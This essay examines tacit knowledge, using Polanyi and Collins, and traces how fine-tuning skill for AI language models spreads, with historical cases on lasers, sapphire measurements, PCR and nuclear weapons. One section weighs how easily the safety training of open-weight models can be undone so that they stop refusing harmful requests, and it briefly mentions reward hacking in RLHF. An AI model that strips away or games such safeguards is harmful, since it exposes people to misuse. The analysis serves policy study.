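# Tacit knowledge and the spread of skill in fine-tuning AI models

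## What tacit knowledge is, and what fine-tuning a model involves

Competent readers can fail to make a method work even when scientists have published it in full. The sociologist Harry Collins observed this in the early 1970s among physicists who were copying a new type of laser. He recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the journals carried good instructions, but nobody who had only those instructions got a beam. Those readers lacked tacit knowledge, which is know-how that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody can write down, well enough for a reader to act on it. Codified knowledge, by contrast, is recorded in papers, code, data, model files or tools, and anyone can copy it without meeting the people who made it.

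The distinction matters for two abilities in artificial intelligence. One is training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that people find its answers good. The other is undoing the safety training of a model whose files are public, so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. If these abilities can be learned from written material, anyone with suitable computers can acquire them. If they are learned mainly through practice and contact with experienced people, they will spread more slowly and to fewer people, and a government that wants to limit them will have more ways to do so.

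### Knowing more than one can tell

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His slogan was that "we can know more than we can tell". Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, points out that this could mean either that we cannot tell everything at any one time or that there are things we can never tell. The slogan implies a lasting barrier to putting knowledge into words only if it has the second meaning.

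Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, argued largely from examples. We can recognize a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. A cyclist who tips by an angle α must steer toward the tilt, into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed, but knowing this rule does not help a child learn to ride.

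He also cited an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when asked.

Polanyi concluded that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable." Even a written rule works only for a reader who can understand and apply it, and that ability is tacit. Someone who has never seen a car can memorise a driving manual but will still have to find the parts, try the operations and practise until they no longer think about the text. If Polanyi is right, no document is complete by itself, and it makes more sense to ask how much a particular reader has to add.

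### Collins's two classifications

Polanyi was interested in the individual mind. Collins wanted to know how skill passes from one group to another, so *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) defines tacit knowledge as knowledge that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot, or do not, set out in formulas, diagrams or instructions. The paper distinguishes five kinds, which kitchen examples illustrate about as well as laboratory ones.

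- *Concealed knowledge.* The expert keeps back a trick of the trade, or the journal has no room for it. A restaurant prints the recipe for its sauce and omits the anchovy paste.
- *Mismatched salience.* Expert and learner attend to different things, so the expert does not think to mention what the learner does not know to ask. A cook on the coast sends a cake recipe to a friend high in the mountains, and neither of them thinks about altitude.
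- *Ostensive knowledge.* Words and pictures fail where pointing or touching succeeds, as with how firm bread dough should feel.
- *Unrecognized knowledge.* The expert does something important without realizing that it matters, and the learner picks up the habit. A baker always leaves the dough on the shelf above the stove because there is space there, and the warmth makes it rise.
- *Uncognized knowledge.* People do a thing with no idea how they do it. Collins's own example is speaking one's native language in well-formed phrases. He left it open whether science will one day explain such abilities.

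Collins described four ways a difficult skill can move out of these categories and become routine. Contact between people brings out what one side had hidden, overlooked or could only show. Better science lets people recognize previously unrecognized knowledge and write it down. Skill that is still tacit can spread through a community until many people have it. Someone may also package the procedure in a "turnkey" form that people can use without the original skill. This last route is unusually cheap for software, because copying a working program is almost free.

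Collins's later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) divides tacit knowledge again, this time by what prevents people from writing it down. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge people could describe if they took the trouble, such as how to lift a sticking door while turning the key. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and includes the rules of a language and the sense of what other road users expect that lets a cyclist ride in traffic.

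In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins holds that relational and somatic knowledge can both in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". Relational knowledge includes secrets and mismatched salience, is tacit "for no deep reason", and covers much of what he thinks the laser builders lacked. He illustrates the limit set by collective knowledge with a master baker. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but judging which loaves are acceptable depends on the standards of the people who eat them.

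Philosophers dispute whether collective tacit knowledge exists, though it is the kind with the best claim to be impossible ever to write down. Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, argues that the case for it confuses claims about logical necessity with factual claims about groups, and that a social account of understanding can explain the same things without it.

Collins remarked that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle by Polanyi's formula, which would make that aspect of cycling less tacit. Thornton finds this odd, because a robot doesn't change what a human cyclist knows. This seems correct as a point about knowledge, but for the spread of a capability the robot is what matters, because its owner needs no sense of balance to make it ride. Zwart (2013), in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, proposes that anyone who describes knowledge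 as tacit or explicit should say for whom and when, which keeps the two issues separate.

Until someone writes relational knowledge down, it looks and feels, as Collins says, just like the other kinds, and a learner still needs contact with a person who has it. Repeated failures therefore show that something was missing from the documents, but not whether it could have been included. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, notes that for Collins secrets are tacit only in relation to specific circumstances and relationships; the holder may have all of it in a notebook. Concealed knowledge, in the narrow sense of know-how that its holders could write down but choose to keep back, can become public overnight through a leak, a resignation or a change of company policy, whereas skill that nobody has managed to put into words cannot leak in that way.

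### From text prediction to a chat model

A chat model starts as a predictor of text. Developers take a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and tune them until the network assigns high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of writing. The result, a base model, continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), a researcher who has helped train many openly released models, gives an example in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that had received further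 training, gave two sentences about Bush's presidency and stopped.

Post-training is everything that developers do to a model after its initial training to predict text. Lambert treats the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022 as the standard one. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers assemble careful examples of questions with good answers and continue next-token training on those alone. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format.

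The developers then need human judgement. People find it hard to write down what makes an answer good, much as they find it hard to say how they know a face, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. So the developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and have people choose between them. With these choices they train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as the human judges would. For one pair, the loss (the number that training makes smaller) is

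L = −ln σ( r(x, c) − r(x, d) )

Here x is the prompt, c is the answer the judge chose and d is the answer the judge rejected. The reward model's scores for the two answers are r(x, c) and r(x, d). The natural logarithm is ln, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability. The formula assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a judge prefers c to d depends only on the difference between their scores.

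Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model assigns a probability of 82 per cent to the judge's actual choice. The loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.70, and training would shift the scores much more strongly towards the judge's choice. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5, and a single score has no meaning by itself.

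Reinforcement learning comes last, and the whole procedure takes its name from it: reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In early work this algorithm was usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). The trouble is that the reward model is only a rough substitute for human judges, and hard optimization against it exploits its errors. Lambert's examples of the results include repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow and ends in a wildly wrong answer. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

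R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β [ ln π(y | x) − ln π₀(y | x) ]

In this formula, y is the model's answer to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer, and R(x, y) is the penalized reward. The model in training assigns the answer probability π(y | x), and the starting model assigns it probability π₀(y | x). The positive number β sets how strongly the formula penalizes drift from the starting model. The penalty is called a KL penalty because the average of the bracket over answers drawn from the model in training is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

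In *Lecture 4* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert gives 0.01 to 0.1 as a common range for β. If β is 0.05 and each token of a 200-token answer is 1.22 times as likely under the model in training as under the starting model, the bracket is 200 × ln 1.22, or about 40, and the penalty is about 2. The small changes at each token thus add up to a penalty that reduces a score of 3 to a reward of about 1.

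Developers have since extended the recipe. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. A newer kind of reinforcement learning rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, for example on a mathematics problem. Lambert now treats RLHF as one of several components of post-training.

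### What the formulas leave out

The reward-model loss takes one line of code. Lambert attributes the difficulty mostly to mistakes that raise no error message, so training runs to the end and the model learns the wrong thing. A programmer may include the tokens of the user's prompt in the loss, though the model did not write them. They may assign the reward to the last position in the array instead of the last token of the answer. They may also use old probabilities in place of current ones, which disables one of PPO's safeguards against large steps. Memory is another difficulty, because PPO in its usual form keeps four networks in memory (the model in training, its frozen starting version, the reward model and a network that predicts future reward). For models of 7 billion parameters, this takes about 56 gigabytes before training has stored anything else.

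Fine-tuning also involves searching for good settings. According to Lambert, developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the final few runs. For Tülu 3, the team ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on 7-billion-parameter models before it had a final model. For a new base model, he recommends trying ten learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) over a wide range, searching more closely around the best ones, and repeating the most promising runs with different random seeds. He calls published results in the field "often noisy and hard to reproduce" and says that no book could give an exact recipe for a specific need.

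Only some of this knowledge seems tacit in Polanyi's sense. The silent mistakes seem to be cases of mismatched salience, because a reader can act on "leave the prompt out of the loss" once somebody has written it down, as Lambert now has. Finding the right settings mostly takes computing power, since a team that cannot guess the right learning rate can try ten. Some of the missing knowledge is concealed, as Lambert describes much of the leading research as hidden inside large technology companies. Interpreting test scores is closer to what Polanyi meant. Lambert advises trainers to evaluate many models on a fixed set of tests until they develop an intuition for which scores rarely change, because a fall of 10 to 20 points on one of those means that something is badly broken. A trainer can read this rule but needs experience with many models to apply it.

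### Safety training and open weights

Safety training is post-training that makes a model decline harmful requests. It can use the methods already described, with example conversations in which the right answer is a refusal and preference pairs in which the judge favours the refusal. Lambert mentions safety as an early and popular use of RLHF. He also describes models that refused too much, and an industry that has since settled on a narrower set of harms. Safety training of this sort changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, rather than adding a separate safeguard, so the model becomes likely to refuse requests it would probably have complied with before.

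A company that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can add filters, watch for misuse and close accounts. It gives up those controls with an open-weight release, because anyone can download, run and alter the model. The download normally contains the weights, a description of the network, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. It often lacks the training data, human judgements, reward model and training code, and it rarely includes a record of failed runs. (The Allen Institute for AI does release its data and code.) Recipients can therefore use the model without acquiring much of the skill that produced it.

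That gap is serious for someone who wants to build a better model. Someone who only wants to remove the refusals may not need to close it, since altering a finished model is a different job from making one. Lambert says that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, even if they do little for its harder capabilities. But he also says that models that have already been through heavy post-training can be much harder to change than base models, and gives the removal of needless refusals as an example. He adds that starting from the base model is often best. Developers who release a chat model often release its base model too, and the base model has had little or no safety training to remove.

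### The forms in which skill can travel

"Published" can mean very different things. The table lists the main forms in which fine-tuning skill reaches people who lack it.

| Form | What it supplies | What the user must still bring |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea, the formulas, the main settings | Working code, data, the unstated settings, an eye for silent mistakes |
| Code | Every step of the computation, including steps the paper omits | Data, hardware, compatible software, new settings for a different model |
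| Data | Examples and judgements that would be costly to collect again | A training method, and a sense of whether the data suit the model |
| Model file | The finished result of training | Hardware to run it, and skill only in order to change it |
| Packaged tool | A whole procedure behind a few commands | Input in the right form, hardware, a way to tell whether the result is good |
| Hired service | The use of other people's skill | Money, a clear request, the provider's consent |

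The hired service differs from the others because the skill stays with the provider. Lambert says a large industry sells RLHF and related training, in business worth millions of dollars, because no exact recipe is possible. Customers get results they could not produce themselves, but the provider can refuse to do the work.

The judges only choose between pairs of answers, and nobody writes down a rule for a good one. Yet a reward model trained on their choices holds a usable approximation of their taste, and anyone with the file can copy it in minutes. Philosophers may disagree about whether this makes collective knowledge explicit, but the person who downloads the file benefits either way. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can also pass on part of a skill that the first model's makers never described.

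### How to compare one case with another

Collins thought that scientific papers should report how hard the work was, which he called a "second order measure of skill". He drafted an example with illustrative figures: 17 months and about 165 runs to the first success, then around 7 runs for each new sample. This information matters because someone who believes that a minute is enough to learn to ride a bicycle will fall off a few times and conclude that bicycles do not work. Papers rarely include it, so for most technologies one has to piece it together from histories, interviews and code repositories, mainly using four measures.

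The most telling test is whether anyone succeeded from documents alone. The reader's background matters, since an engineer who has trained ten similar models already knows a good deal that is not in the document. The test also assumes that people can recognize success. It is easy to tell when a laser works, but when Collins turned to early gravitational-wave detectors, he could not say who had a working one, because that was what the physicists were arguing about. Collins and Evans, in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, argue that scientists in such disputes have to fall back on judgements of one another's competence. Safeguard removal is more like the laser case, at least as far as refusals go, because anyone can see whether the model declines. Success is harder to recognize when training a model on preferences, as it was with the detectors. Lambert recalls papers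 whose small models beat GPT-4 on automatic chat tests and then found hardly any users.

The time taken to succeed is easier to establish but also easier to misread. A two-year gap between a publication and its first copy may reflect missing skill, but it may also mean that nobody had the money or much interest in trying. Working time is a better guide than calendar time where the records give it. The time taken to succeed a second time also matters, because some skills stay difficult after the first success.

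The number of failures is the weakest of the measures. People seldom publish failed attempts, so the success rate is usually unknown, and a method can look easy because only the people who succeeded wrote about it.

The last measure is what stood in for experience. It may have been a visit from someone who had done the work, a new employee, a code repository, enough computing power to try every setting, a finished model to start from, or an AI system that gave advice. This measure best distinguishes the kinds of knowledge. If a file or a paragraph of text ended the failures, the missing knowledge was something people can write down, and it will be easier for the next person to acquire. If only the arrival of an experienced colleague ended them, some of the knowledge was probably still tacit for that reader at that time.

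## Copying a laser and a crystal measurement from published papers

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed physicists in Britain who were trying to build a transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser, or TEA laser. The laser was small and cheap, which makes it a fair test of how far written instructions can take a competent reader. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and for instruments that any laser laboratory would have. Someone who had built one before could make the simpler version in a few days. A laboratory that failed was therefore probably not short of money or machinery.

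A gas laser needs an electrical discharge that spreads evenly through the gas. Above a few thousandths of atmospheric pressure, the current tends to collapse into an arc. The TEA design avoids this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. It also sends the current across the path of the beam rather than along it, which keeps the voltage manageable. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had a TEA laser working in early 1968 and kept it secret for two years. Most British physicists learned of it from a short note in New Scientist in January 1970, and the first journal article followed that June.

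### Who managed to build the laser

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were building them. He used snowball sampling, asking at each laboratory for the names of others. To look for groups he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. These searches found three, four and one laboratories respectively, all of which he already knew about. He interviewed the builders at length, toured their laboratories, and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. He judged whether the skill had passed from one place to another by whether the laser worked. He told Physics Today that the beam of a working laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

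None of the people Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with one that had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff moves. Collins counted twelve such links, four of them long-term moves such as fellowships and student placements. Even after a visit, builders often failed and had to call or travel again. It also mattered whom they asked. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

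The experts were sometimes wrong about their own machines. One laboratory gave others the equations for the shape of its electrodes, curves known as Rogowski profiles, and the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this could not overcome the difficulties. Another British laboratory made the shapes roughly with templates and a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both had complete success, so although the equations were correct, a rough approximation was enough. Collins estimated that cooperation between the British laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

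In another case, a scientist at Origin realized that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (inductance is a circuit's opposition to changes in current). Builders at the time thought the inductance quite insignificant, and he said that only previous experience had allowed him to see that it mattered. The laboratory with the working laser could have written honest instructions and still left out this crucial detail.

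Collins gave Physics Today a similar example in 2021. People who worked only from a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode so long that its inductance stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not how long the wires should be. Someone who knew that the lead's length mattered could easily add a written instruction to keep it short.

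Some of the builders understood the laser so poorly that no document could have been complete. One person working on the second version of the laser had four contradictory theories of how it worked. A British group outside Collins's sample built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work or explain why it failed, and gave up.

### What the builders kept back

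Scientists also left details out of their papers on purpose. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always proves that its authors have done the thing but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins thought the early articles, at least, were meant to claim priority and did little else. Some of his respondents thought those articles would have done more to mislead a builder than to help.

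Scientists were more polite in person. Nobody reported a laboratory flatly refusing a visit, but some hosts showed only part of the apparatus. Others answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, which protects a secret well when the visitor does not know what to ask. Collins attributes most of this to competition between universities. He once deliberately told scientists at one laboratory about useful progress at another, and they made no attempt to contact it. The British laboratory that helped the others most was a government one, far enough ahead that competition from them posed little threat.

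This was concealed knowledge. The transformer's owners, by contrast, did not mention its inductance because they did not know it mattered. Collins did not work out how much each kind of gap contributed to the failures. His praise of the published instructions in 2021 also conflicts with his statement in 1974 that the publications "seemed to have had no significant information content." The earlier judgement deserves more weight because he made it while the interviews were fresh. But it also makes the study weaker evidence about the limits of writing, since the builders who failed were working from poor instructions.

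### How much the laser study proves

The study covered only seven laboratories, and Collins chose the case because it illustrated his argument. He said it was probably "untypically suitable" because the field was new, so physicists had not picked up its skills during their training, and much of the skill was visible in the hardware. Help was also easy to get. Physicists who could telephone someone with a working laser had little reason to keep working from the journals, so the study cannot show how long a determined group without such help would have taken. The failed attempts from written sources are some evidence, but Collins doesn't say how many there were or how long they lasted.

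Good groups also seem to have come close to Origin without being taught. The helpful British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind Origin in building the second version of the laser. Collins accepted that someone might even reinvent the laser without reading about it.

The best evidence on how much a written account could convey is in one of Collins's footnotes. A later article in the Review of Scientific Instruments gave scale drawings, electrical layouts, coordinates, photographs, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a tool to do the difficult machining. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from it. The laboratory first telephoned the authors to check that the tolerances were correct, and after the call it decided to have a contractor make the electrodes, in graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know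 whether the laser would work.

The call could be taken as proof that even excellent instructions need to be supplemented by personal contact, but it seems at least as reasonable to conclude that the contact needed had shrunk from several visits to one conversation. The laboratory asked about tolerances, a point on which the equations for the electrodes had misled an earlier builder. A sentence in the article on how much error the design allowed might have made the call unnecessary.

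### The sapphire measurement

Instructions for the sapphire measurement had been in print for years, but the learners still had not succeeded after their first week with an expert. A group at Moscow State University, led by Vladimir Braginsky, had reported for about 20 years that sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, ring for an extraordinarily long time. Physicists elsewhere wanted to know whether this was true because they were choosing a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, and a material that rings longer disturbs the measurement less.

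The figure in dispute was the quality factor, or Q. For a crystal that vibrates f times a second,

Q = π f τ

where τ is the time the vibration takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size. The samples vibrated at around 40,000 cycles a second. At that frequency a Q of 100 million means that τ is about 13 minutes, while a Q of 20 million means less than 3 minutes. The Moscow group reported values of up to 400 million at room temperature. Collins found that until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million, although groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried.

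To make the measurement, an experimenter hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing with an electric field, and uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. The thread, its clamp and the remaining air all take energy from the crystal, so nearly every mistake makes the reading too low. This made the Moscow group's high readings more credible, but it also made their measurement harder to copy, because a low reading could come from either a bad crystal or a clumsy measurement.

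Members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998. Soon afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks testing it in 20 arrangements of the suspension without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that this piece was not as good as he had said. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece. The group worked 90 hours in a week, and in mid-June they measured a Q of more than 100 million. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the result at Stanford, on American sapphire, with no Russian present.

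Much of what Checkhov taught them sounds simple. The Glasgow group had pumped air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run. He halved the pumping time, because a poorer vacuum was good enough for everything except the final measurement. He hung the crystal on a very short thread, which was less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. He used fine Chinese silk instead of the group's steel piano wire.

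The thread also needed grease, which was harder to write instructions for. One method was to grease a thicker thread with lard, wipe it, hang the crystal on it to leave a faint ring of grease, and then switch to the fine thread. The other was to run the fine thread behind one's ear or across the bridge of one's nose. Only some people had suitable skin, and the Glasgow experimenters eventually recorded in their notebooks whose grease was on which thread. Too little grease made the thread stick and slip, while too much let the crystal wobble. One experimenter could judge roughly from the ring that there was not quite enough grease, but he couldn't say in numbers how much was right.

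The Glasgow leader thought the main lesson was patience. His group used to accept a reading once several runs had agreed, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed it. Trust mattered too, because without it the group might reasonably have concluded that sapphire was nothing special and stopped. They had not seen a high Q in Moscow or anywhere else, but they never doubted the Russian result through months of failure, because they had watched Checkhov work and his predictions about their apparatus kept coming true. Such confidence isn't a manual skill, though, and a believable report of how hard the work was could supply much of it.

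Several facts weaken the case for personal contact. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, had already said that a fatty film "(e.g., pork fat)" where the thread touched the crystal was important. It also contained a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, though Collins says a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic. In July 1999, a month after the Glasgow success, an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian results with tungsten wire. Three weeks of Glasgow's failures are weak evidence about skill, because the crystal was poor. The 20-year delay also had other causes, including the Cold War and the suspicion that the Russians had special crystals developed for military use. Collins claims only that missing tacit knowledge caused "at least some" of it. The clearest effect of the visits was to show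 the Glasgow group which of many printed and unprinted details to take seriously.

### Skills that became equipment

A laboratory that can't learn a skill can sometimes buy what the skill produces. Origin and another North American laboratory sold two Canadian firms the patent rights to versions of the TEA laser, and supplied them with engineers' drawings and continuing advice. By the time Collins wrote, one British laboratory had bought a finished laser after failing to build its own.

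The cyclotron, an early machine for accelerating atomic particles, followed the same pattern over a longer period. Ernest Lawrence invented it at Berkeley, and Berkeley Lab's *A New Lab for a New Science* describes his laboratory as the place where physicists received their "initiation into the new art". Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, says that the Berkeley group published many papers on the machine, but that early builders elsewhere often could not make it work without the help of one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Today a company can buy a synchrotron, a more advanced accelerator, for industrial work such as making computer chips.

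The history of the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA, shows how such a change happens. Heat separates the two strands, short pieces of DNA attach at the ends of the chosen stretch, and an enzyme builds a new partner for each strand. Each round can double the number of copies, so 30 perfect rounds would turn one copy into about a billion. The idea is simple enough that Kary Mullis, who had it in April 1983 while working at the company Cetus, assumed someone must have tried it already.

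Making PCR work was much harder. Fore, Wiechers and Cook-Deegan (2006) report in *The effects of business practices, licensing, and intellectual property on development* that Mullis's first two experiments failed and that he saw signs of success only in December 1983. A larger team did not get reliable results until November 1984. Fore and colleagues conclude that Cetus took two years to file for a patent and publish mainly because of these difficulties, not because it wanted secrecy. According to Dennis, other laboratories that took up PCR each tended to depend on one technician with "golden hands".

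The trouble was partly that the heat destroyed the enzyme, so somebody had to add more in every round. The Cetus team replaced it with a heat-resistant enzyme from a bacterium that lives in hot springs. Nobody had to add more after that, so a machine could run the whole cycle of heating and cooling. Cetus and its partner Perkin-Elmer were selling the machines and a kit of chemicals by November 1987, less than two years after the first paper. Their joint venture's net sales rose from $4 million to more than $26 million in two years, and by 1991 more than a thousand papers a year cited the original publications.

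This happened without anyone putting the technicians' skill into words, because the engineers changed the task so that it needed less skill. In principle the buyer still depended on the seller for the enzyme and the machine, but in practice this gave the seller limited control. The drug company Roche, which bought the PCR rights in 1991, later gave a court a list of more than 200 people it believed were infringing its patents by using another firm's enzyme. Roche sued the firm but not the scientists.

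Equipment does not remove every difficulty, however. For *The dissemination, standardization and routinization of a molecular biological technique*, Jordan and Lynch (1998) interviewed scientists, managers, technicians and forensic case workers who used PCR about a decade after its invention. They found that it had standard uses in many places but was also a "highly flexible and often problematic procedure". A kit works best on the job its makers designed it for. A forensic laboratory with an unusual sample may still need someone with experience, even though a hospital runs the same reaction every day without trouble.

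### Psychologists following a protocol

Scientists now publish far more than the laser builders did, often including their data, materials and computer code. In *Replication After Collins* (2025), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues examined whether this has made published instructions sufficient for repeating a study. They followed 16 Dutch-funded projects, most of them in psychology, in which researchers repeated important earlier studies as exactly as they could. They interviewed the leaders of all 16 and about 20 other researchers, and watched the work in six projects that were still running.

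Many of the researchers expected to just follow the original procedure. One thought she only had to move the tasks to a new version of the software. But the instructions were vague, and many teams had to ask the original authors what they had done. A researcher who praised the original paper for its detail said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. Recent protocols, written with replication in mind, had the same problem. The manager of a laboratory that took part in several large joint replications still needed a video call with the people who wrote one protocol to clarify it.

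Some of the work depended on manner and touch. In one experiment the assistant had to be "strict and cold" to put participants under stress. She learned this by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants, so they would know how it felt. An assistant learning to use an eye tracker was told that she had to "get a feeling for it", should practise on a roommate, and could phone any of three people if she got stuck.

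These findings support Collins on how researchers learn in practice, but they do not show what a reader could do alone. As with the laser, help was available and people used it. The funder also required replications to be as exact as possible, so when a protocol was unclear, a team had to find out what the original authors had chosen instead of picking a sensible answer itself. Someone who only wants a device or a method to work has more freedom, as the American laboratory with the banister rail did.

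The psychologists also lacked the laser builders' clear sign of success. If the expected effect did not appear, the team might have run the experiment badly, or the original result might have been a fluke. Many psychologists tried to prevent arguments by deciding in advance what would count as a successful replication. One team, repeating a study in which 98 per cent of participants had reportedly behaved as predicted, debated whether to require 50 or 75 per cent. They settled on 75, partly because reviewers might find 50 too lenient. But in a project spread over several laboratories, some results failed the agreed criteria and team members still disagreed about whether those laboratories had reproduced the effect.

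## Nuclear weapons: copying a design without its designers

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that some of the knowledge needed to build a bomb is not in textbooks and could die with the people who hold it. Many people believe instead that the bomb cannot be uninvented, because the physics will always be in the textbooks. The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), is still the main attempt to measure what a bomb programme can and cannot get from documents.

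### The uninvention argument

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that written knowledge held in many libraries will last unless society collapses, but that a skill decays when people stop practising it and disappears if they train no successors. They claim that designing and making a bomb depends on this kind of skill. If it does, a long enough halt (they suggest two generations) would leave the world with the documents but nobody who could act on them. Later builders could still make a bomb, but they would have to redo much of the original work. In that "important (though qualified)" sense, the weapon would no longer be an invention that people could simply copy.

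The claim about skill rests partly on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. American designers simulated explosions with programs of 100,000 to a million lines of code, which approximated some of the physics and omitted some. Designers therefore adjusted the programs to match real tests, and thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Knowing when to trust the program took experience. A new designer with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. By one estimate, the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One interviewee had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but failed because the knowledge was "too dynamic".

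Many of these people opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to stress judgement that only tests could train. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. Nor did the computer specialists, who had some reason to praise their own programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the designers had worked on advanced weapons, in which small changes can ruin the result. Simpler weapons are less sensitive to such changes, so the interviews are poor evidence about a country's first bomb.

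In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of the first atomic bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists were right about the theory but had badly underestimated the engineering. This growth shows that building a bomb took far more than theory, but not that the additional knowledge was impossible to write down, because some of it was facts that nobody had yet measured.

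### Builders who had a design to work from

The Soviet Union had a design but nobody who had worked on it. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the bomb that the Americans later dropped on Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided with a few colleagues that it would be safer to copy this bomb than to rely on their own design. Engineering caused most of the trouble, and the copy took four years, slightly longer than the American wartime Manhattan Project had taken to build the original. Khariton asked for 70 people, had to explain why he wanted so many, and eventually needed many times that number. He recalled that Fuchs's information had done little to reduce the experimental work and that his team had to repeat all the American calculations.

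Those four years are weaker evidence than they seem. The Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by the war, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Stalin's scientists had good reason to check stolen figures in any case. The documents also saved effort, because they gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

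More than twenty members of Britain's wartime team had worked at Los Alamos, and after an American law ended the collaboration in 1946, they helped to write a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain the principle, but none of them had seen every part of the work, and their knowledge of plutonium metallurgy was "sketchy". In 1944 planners had expected Britain's postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The first test took place that October, five years after work began.

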